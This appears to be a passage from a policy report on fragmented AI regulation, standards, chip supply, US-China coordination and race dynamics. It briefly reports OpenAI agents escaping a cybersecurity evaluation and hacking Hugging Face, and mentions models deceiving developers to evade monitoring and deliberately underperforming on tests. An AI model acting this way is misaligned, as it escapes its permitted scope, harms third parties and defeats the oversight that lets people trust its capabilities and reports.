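The inputs are guesses, but the result shows that even a fairly likely upset wouldn't make China the favorite. Surprises matter more, relative to the total, for regions that are far behind. If Europe's ordinary chance is 2%, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a cheap method that would raise it to 10%, then

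0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

More than a third of Europe's chance would come from an event that has only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

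## How differing rules and standards split AI development

Fragmentation is the splitting of AI rules, standards or supply into incompatible regional systems. Divided chip supplies affect which region builds transformative AI first, because a developer without chips falls behind. Differing laws and standards have much less effect on which region is first and mostly affect safety, since a regulator in one region may never see the tests and incident reports that a developer files in another.

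### Three kinds of fragmentation

Laws differ because governments worry about different harms. Chinese regulators check chatbots for political content, the EU includes fundamental rights in its list of risks, and California's frontier law concentrates on catastrophes. Legislators also set different compute thresholds for safety duties. Kimi K3, for example, is above the EU's threshold but well below the one California and South Korea chose. Models could still be treated differently if the thresholds were identical, because the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's duties, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it (METR, 2026).

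A technical standard explains in detail how to meet a general requirement, such as keeping adequate logs. Standards split a market when one region doesn't accept another's certificates. That can happen even if both regions require the same test, because a regulator usually needs an agreement between governments before it can rely on a foreign laboratory. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment, but they have none for AI models.

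When governments restrict exports, buyers look for sellers who can't cut them off. American chip controls and Beijing's efforts to replace Nvidia are splitting the supply of AI chips in this way. Software makes the split harder to reverse, because engineers who have spent years tuning their code for Huawei's chips would have to redo much of that work to return to Nvidia's.

These splits don't always occur together. Europe and the United States have different AI laws but buy the same chips. A Chinese developer could obey every European rule and still be unable to buy an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

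### Who writes the standards

ISO and IEC, two organizations in Geneva, write international standards through committees of national delegates. Their joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

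The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which describes how a company should manage its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and make someone responsible for it. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards from a list of 38, and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and fix the failures it finds. Outside auditors can then certify the company. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities, so a certificate is very little help in judging whether a particular frontier model is dangerous.

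In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have had a joint AI committee since 2021. Their standards can have legal effects that ISO's lack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard, the committee drafts it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise.

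NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and comes with no certification. CAISI, the office that tested DeepSeek and Kimi, is part of NIST.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is much more specific. Under its standard for generative AI services, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the sampled answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use these criteria when deciding whether to register a service, so companies have little choice but to follow them.

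European committees prefer to start from international texts, and CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full. They couldn't do so with ISO/IEC 42001, because the European Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. ISO's standard lets a company set many of its own objectives, whereas the Act requires a system that keeps each product within the law. A company with an ISO certificate must therefore do more before it can sell a high-risk AI system in Europe.

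#### How far the European standards have got

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They were due in August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if national members had already approved it in an earlier round. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. The drawback is that any comments from the earlier round have to wait for the next version.

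The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules, the standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14.

The other standards are less advanced. The cybersecurity standard has been out for comment since May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The logging standard is listed for publication on May 30, 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. If the Commission again needs three months to approve it, companies will have it only about three months before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The hurry has also drawn attention to how the committees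 work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

None of this settles how to test a frontier model. The standards on the Commission's list cover high-risk systems such as hiring software. Developers of frontier models rely on the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption of compliance.

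### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it to the public in the EU, California, mainland China and South Korea. The company would probably be Chinese, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models to the Chinese public. It signs the EU's Code and has to meet roughly these requirements:

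| Jurisdiction | Tests | Filings | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluations of four kinds of severe risk, usually with outside evaluators | Notice of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP; safety framework; model report before release; public summary of training data | First report within 2 to 15 days, then regular updates |
| California | The company's own assessments of catastrophic risk | Published safety plan and release report; summaries of risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
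| China | Security assessment, including the question-bank tests | Registration with the internet regulator | Prompt reports of unlawful content and users' misuse |
| South Korea | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | Results to the science ministry; a local representative for large foreign companies | A system for monitoring and responding to accidents, with no deadline in days in the act |

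The company can reuse much of this work. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists four risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Tests for the first three would also cover most of California's assessment and much of South Korea's. The company can also start its safety plan from one master document. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four measures that recur in American and foreign frontier AI laws, including a written safety framework that the developer keeps up to date.

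The model report for the EU needs more care because, as the law firm BCLP notes, the AI Office must receive it before the model goes on the market. In California, the company can publish its report on the day of release.

The Chinese tests are largely separate. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen doesn't show whether it gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics. The company would probably add filters to the version it offers in China, which would also weaken the other evidence, because tests of the filtered version may not show how the unfiltered one behaves.

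#### Which incidents reach which regulator

The deadlines are compatible, since a company can meet them all by working to the shortest. After the first report, the Code requires an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The same comparison shows that the Chinese duties on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mostly concern illegal content and are not directly connected to catastrophic risks.

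The definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. If thieves copy the model's parameters but nobody is hurt, the Code gives the company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. California counts such a theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the company may not tell the state.

When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, California expects a report even if no harm has followed, but the EU might not. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits finished AI systems better than the frontier models inside them. The Commission has broadened the definition to cover cybersecurity breaches, but only in guidelines that don't bind developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins also finds the Code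 unclear about which incidents a company must report.

#### Where the duties conflict

Most of these differences only create extra work, but two could make it impossible for the company to obey every law. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office demanded logs from a server in Beijing, the company might have to break either EU or Chinese law.

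An American developer could face similar pressure from its own government. A company that has signed the Code must describe a new model to the EU before releasing it there. The US government has asked developers to hold models back from British testers. If it also asked them to withhold technical reports from the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to delay its European launch or ignore either the US request or the EU requirement.

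### What fragmentation costs

Repeating the tests costs little by the standards of frontier AI. The Future Society's method, described earlier, gives about €1.05 million for internal and outside testing of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If all four jurisdictions insisted on a complete round of their own, the bill would be

4 × €1.05 million ≈ €4.2 million

or about half a percent of a billion-dollar training run. Delay would again cost far more. If each round took four weeks and the company ran them one after another, it would lose 12 extra weeks, or about $1.2 billion for a model that adds $5 billion a year to revenue. A developer would presumably avoid this by running the rounds in parallel or launching in one region at a time. But only a small number of people can competently test a model for help with biological weapons, and four governments would be competing for them.

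A more serious problem is that regulators often can't take safety evidence from another country at face value. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that testers give it, and on which tests they choose, as the conflicting results for DeepSeek V4 showed. A foreign regulator who receives only a summary can't tell whether a low score on a dangerous skill means that the model is safe or that the test was careless. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that makes a related complaint about Europe's own rules. The Future Society and other signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check.

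Governments can share the work of testing AI models when they want to, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. But that was about the easiest case for cooperation, because the two are close allies and the model came from a third country.

Incident reports are also hard to share across borders. California's law lets the state share them with the federal government and other state agencies but doesn't mention foreign regulators. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk reports that by November the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected. The Commission would not have needed to ask such basic questions if it had a working exchange of reports with other regulators. ISO and IEC are drafting a standard list of the data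 an AI incident report should contain, which would at least make the reports comparable.

Fragmentation could also let developers choose the laxest place to work. The evidence for this is weak for training, since most frontier rules apply where a model is sold, regardless of where it was trained. Companies do choose where to release models, and in 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from users based in the EU. Open-weight models are harder to control, because a company can publish a model's parameters wherever the rules are most permissive and people everywhere can download them. Even the strictest regulator then has no practical way to keep the model out.

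### The case for letting rules differ

Defenders of varied rules reply that nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI, so governments shouldn't all commit to the same method. CSIS describes the American states as "laboratories of democracy". Their most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. A single worldwide rule would have prevented this comparison. CSIS thinks the modest laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress.

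A shared rule also means a shared mistake. Suppose a test has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If three governments all rely on that test, the chance remains 70%. If they use three independent tests that are equally good, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

This is a good argument for varied tests, but the tests have to differ in what they can detect, which they won't if every government copies the same public benchmarks. Governments also have to tell each other about the flaws they find, or each country is back to something close to its own 70%.

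The argument is much weaker for paperwork. Europe learns nothing by using a different incident form from California's. It would probably be most sensible for governments to share definitions and reporting formats but design their tests separately. At present, their definitions differ, while many evaluators draw on similar tests.

### What experts expect by 2035

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey that ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance will be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. Over 80% chose a number below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. The average was 32. Respondents also expected governments and markets to adopt competing standards for accountability, security, transparency and safety.

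The wording of the question makes this result less striking. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defined the coherent end of the scale as all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and the other end as each major country running its own competing framework. Very few areas of international affairs would score high on that scale. Someone who expected shared safety tests and quick exchange of incident reports, but no enforcement, could reasonably have answered 40.

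The sample is also narrow. CFR recruited its own members and people from a network of partner institutes, and did not try to represent experts in general. Of the 232 respondents who gave background information, 84% lived in North America and 3%, about seven people, lived in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is decent evidence of what the American foreign policy community expects, but almost no evidence of what people in Beijing expect. It also closed before the Hugging Face attack. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, so some might answer differently now.

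### Rival supplies of AI technology

Chips, cloud services and models are splitting at different speeds. Chips have split the most, because they are physical goods made in a few factories and a government can license their sale. Cloud services followed in November 2026 with the American rule on rented chips. Models have split the least. American developers keep their closed models out of China, but Chinese developers publish open-weight models that anyone can run, including on American chips.

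American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models in growing numbers because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. In a report of November 20, 2026, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

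A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China. The model could still have hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, and nobody can reliably find these by inspecting a trillion parameters. This security risk is a good reason for caution in a power grid, but a weaker one in a restaurant delivery app. The claim that these models are hard to remove seems plausible for companies that have retrained one on their own data, but companies that rent access through a marketplace can often switch in an afternoon.

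So far, the spread of Chinese models has barely changed who is ahead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has kept growing quickly, and Chinese labs earn little from models that other companies can host.

The United States is trying to make other countries depend on American suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies offer chips, data centers, models, security and applications as one package, and government lenders can help finance the sale. A year later, the government had still not settled how to promote American AI abroad. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists this as one of three problems facing the government, along with whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how tightly to control access to the best American models.

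Tight control works against the export program. Customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which gives foreign governments reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, such as a downloaded Chinese one. Good chips are much harder to replace, so many countries will probably run Chinese models on American hardware, which would leave them partly dependent on both suppliers.

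A deeper split would affect the race in two opposing ways, which the lag model makes easier to see. Losing rented chips could put a lab like Moonshot about three months further behind. If that were true of China as a whole, its average lag would grow from seven months to ten, and with s at 12 months its chance of being first would fall from 28% to 20%. But separate chips, software and research would also make progress in the two countries less closely linked. If the correlation between their arrival dates fell from 0.98 to 0.95, s would rise to

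60 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 19 months

and China's chance would go back up to 30%. Nobody has measured that correlation, so the near-perfect cancellation is an accident of the numbers. Still, a government that cuts a rival off gains a longer average lead and loses some of its ability to predict what the rival will do.

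## Coordination when the leading developers answer to different governments

No government has authority over all the leading AI developers, so any limit that covers all of them needs an agreement between rivals. Such agreements are hard to reach even when every rival wants more safety, because each may fear that another will cut corners and finish first. The United States and China resumed official talks on AI risks in 2026. By early December they had agreed on little more than a way to warn each other about accidents and a principle for military decisions.

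### A race that every team would rather avoid

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- The safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the chance that the winning team's AI succeeds. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.
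- Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus the level of enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

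Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the leader's advantage in capability. Its expected value is then just under the leader's safety level minus that advantage. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is the leader's safety level times (1 − enmity). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens at

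leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.5 gives full safety.

The payoffs for the smaller lead show why both teams would regret this race:

| What the teams do (lead 0.2, enmity 0.5) | Leader's expected value | Follower's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 0.5 |
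| Only the follower cuts its safety level, to just under 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both cut until neither gains by cutting further | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both teams do better if they both take full precautions than if they race. But if the leader takes full precautions, the follower can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by cutting its safety level. The leader expects this and cuts too, and the cuts continue until the leader's safety level reaches 0.4.

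#### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas to two teams:

| Whose capability each team knows | Disaster if µ = 1, enmity 1 | Disaster if µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | Disaster if µ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
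| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell it is behind has less reason to gamble. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a disaster becomes likely only when all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind. A higher µ makes the race safer because skill counts for more and recklessness for less.

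Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With public capabilities, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

AI companies publish benchmark scores and release dates, so the public case is probably the closest to reality. Secrecy would be a risky remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can make it harder to build the trust the teams would need for an agreement.

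#### What the model leaves out

All the teams in the model are equally hostile to one another, and they know the odds of disaster exactly. Real developers disagree widely about those odds, and a company that thinks the danger is small will cut precautions even when it has a comfortable lead. The model also has a single winner, but in reality a second developer could cause a disaster a month after the first succeeded.

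In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The discussion also makes the point that some safety work makes an AI more effective, so teams have a reason to do it anyway. This is true of visible faults, since few customers would pay for a coding agent that deletes their files, but much less true of dangers that appear only in a far more capable system.

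### Does a large American lead make AI safer?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the gaps remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

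The earlier lag model supports part of this argument. If the American lead were 18 months instead of seven, American developers could stop for 11 months and still be as far ahead as they are now. Assuming a standard deviation of 12 months, a six-month pause would then raise China's chance of being first from 7% to 16%, compared with 28% to 47% at the present lead.

Whether the United States can get such a lead is less clear. Some experts put the US lead at three years or more in late 2022, according to Chow, and it has since shrunk to months despite four years of export controls. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Washington did not restrict rented chips until November 2026, so the next year or two will be a better test of Anthropic's explanation.

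A lead over China also wouldn't end the race between American companies. In the public version of the race model, safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. In July 2026 the top two were Anthropic and OpenAI, one point apart on the Intelligence Index. If OpenAI is a month behind, Anthropic can't spend a year on testing without losing first place, however far behind Moonshot is. Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but none of these would make American developers use their lead to work on safety.

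*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". That seems too harsh, because Anthropic does offer evidence. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker, but it doesn't show that a longer American lead would make American developers more careful.

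#### How rivals might respond

Trying for a decisive lead could also make rivals more hostile. Suppose tighter controls raise the American lead in the race model from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety level stays at 0.4. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3, and the race becomes more dangerous despite the larger lead.

Nobody can measure enmity between countries, so the size of this effect is a matter of judgment. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's projects, starting with cyberattacks. CNAS already advises Washington to study how it might stop China from developing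 AGI, and Chinese planners could easily be studying how to stop the United States.

CNAS nevertheless wants the two governments to talk. It expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and tells policymakers to manage it without choosing either "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". In practice, the United States would keep its technology from helping Chinese developers while making sure that AGI is on the agenda in talks with Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in China, similarly argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

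This middle position seems the most realistic of the three, and both governments already act on it to some extent. Most of the disagreement is about how much hostility to accept in exchange for a given restriction, which this position doesn't settle.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of that period modest. One reason was that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments also wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing treated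 the talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The official talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a new channel. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The two teams ended up discussing AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

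At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it an "AI" dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement.

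An incident channel could still be useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had ordered the attack. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American operation and retaliated. A quick warning from Washington could have prevented that if Beijing had believed it.

The governments haven't explained how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a response. No public report shows that either side has used the channel.

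Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a bigger step than a hotline because it could help each government interpret the other's safety claims. But detailed test methods for cyberattacks or biological weapons reveal what a country's models can do, so both sides will probably withhold the most useful parts.

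Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The word "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that a general starts the operation. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

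The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

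### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China, the EU and more than 25 other governments signed a declaration recognizing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, so this is one of the few safety commitments that American and Chinese developers share.

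The Seoul promises are voluntary, and nobody has the job of checking them. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Later summits have also moved away from safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit a year later focused on access to AI and its use in development.

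National AI safety and security institutes cooperate at a more technical level. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Their staff have tested the same models together to see how much differences in method change the results. This work could eventually let one country rely on another's tests, but China isn't a member, so it doesn't help with the hardest case, coordination between the United States and China.

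The United Nations includes nearly every country but has very little power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly dialogue between governments on AI and a scientific panel that summarizes research without recommending policies. Both exclude military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel can't inspect data centers, but it can give governments a shared account of AI's risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done for climate since 1990.

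### Agreements between companies

Developers could agree on limits without waiting for governments. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limits over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

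A limit requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

The average here is a geometric mean. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. People can make the same predictions, which allows a comparison with human ability.

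Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

Kaplan's objections seem right. A model can become much better at research or hacking through reinforcement learning while its predictions of ordinary text hardly change, so a lab could stay under the limit while building the kind of system the limit was meant to delay. A broad set of private tests would be a better measure, although a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it.

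The proposal would also work only if the nearest competitors joined. If all the American labs stopped at a limit and the Chinese labs didn't, the agreement would be a one-sided American pause. An agreement among American labs alone could still help while they have a lead over China, because it would stop them from racing one another during that time.

#### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit output. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had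 said that safety work need not wait for one.

Matching public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal. A written promise not to train models beyond a certain level would carry much more legal risk for the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Agreements to share safety research or test methods are legally safer because they don't restrict sales.

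Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their caution is understandable, since an exemption for safety could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or startups out. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing. A law limiting training would be safer than an exemption that let companies agree on a limit, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with each other.

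### Checking that rivals comply

The race model gives a rough idea of how good verification has to be. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the follower gets 0.5 if both teams keep to full precautions and about 0.8 if it cheats successfully. Suppose that detection leads to an open race, in which the follower gets only 0.2. If the chance of detection is p, cheating doesn't pay when

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p < 0.5

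which is true whenever p is above 50%. Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation, as long as they caught most of them in time to respond.

A large data center would be difficult to hide. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 40 times the estimate for Kimi K3's final run, would take nine and a half months on 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed. With Huawei chips like those at Horinger, the site would need about 210 megawatts. That is more than Horinger uses, and satellite images were enough to estimate Horinger's size. Inspectors could also check chip sales and customs records.

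It is much harder to find out what the chips at a known site are doing, since a data center that serves customers looks much like one that is training a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen pieces and compare the results with the fingerprints. If 5% of the pieces were false, checking 60 of them would expose at least one with a probability of

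1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Verification would require secure chips that both the United States and China trust. The location tracking that Congress is considering would cover American chips sold abroad but not Huawei's, so the split between American and Chinese hardware makes verification harder. Each country would also want to be sure that the other's inspectors weren't stealing its models.

Even accurate counts of training compute could miss the most important violations. A better algorithm might produce the same capability with a tenth of the compute, and the counts would leave out the compute a lab uses to run models that automate its research. Inspectors would probably also need to test the finished models, interview staff and protect employees who report violations. The two countries could begin with something easier, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centers and checking them against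 satellite images.

### What other regions can bargain with

Some countries without a leading developer supply the chipmaking machines, chips and memory that leading developers need. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could ask for safety information, early access to models or a role in inspections in return for continued supply.

Stopping deliveries would hurt quickly, because most AI computing power is new. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold in a year, the chips installed at the start make up only

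1 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 38%

of the total at the end. A developer that received no new chips for a year would have less than 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A halt in sales of ASML's machines would take longer to affect developers, since existing chip factories would keep running until their machines needed service.

But this threat is hard to make credible. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory companies would lose much of their income, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense. Washington could also retaliate by withholding American parts and software. So far the Dutch and Japanese governments have mostly used their position to support American controls on China. Modest joint requests would be more likely to succeed than a threat from one country. The suppliers could, for instance, require large chip buyers to report their biggest training runs.

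Western Europe can also use its market to get information from developers. The EU already receives safety reports from companies that want to sell frontier models there, which is more than most governments get. The value of that access depends on how much revenue the companies would lose by leaving. Britain has fewer customers, but its AI Security Institute has expertise that developers want. The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models back from British testers shows how easily an ally can lose access to them.

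Countries in the Global South get their influence mainly from their markets and votes. American and Chinese companies both want access to these markets, the largest of which is India's. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States has its own program for exporting AI. A government that can choose between the two suppliers can ask for cheaper computing power, training for its engineers or a say in how companies test models in local languages.

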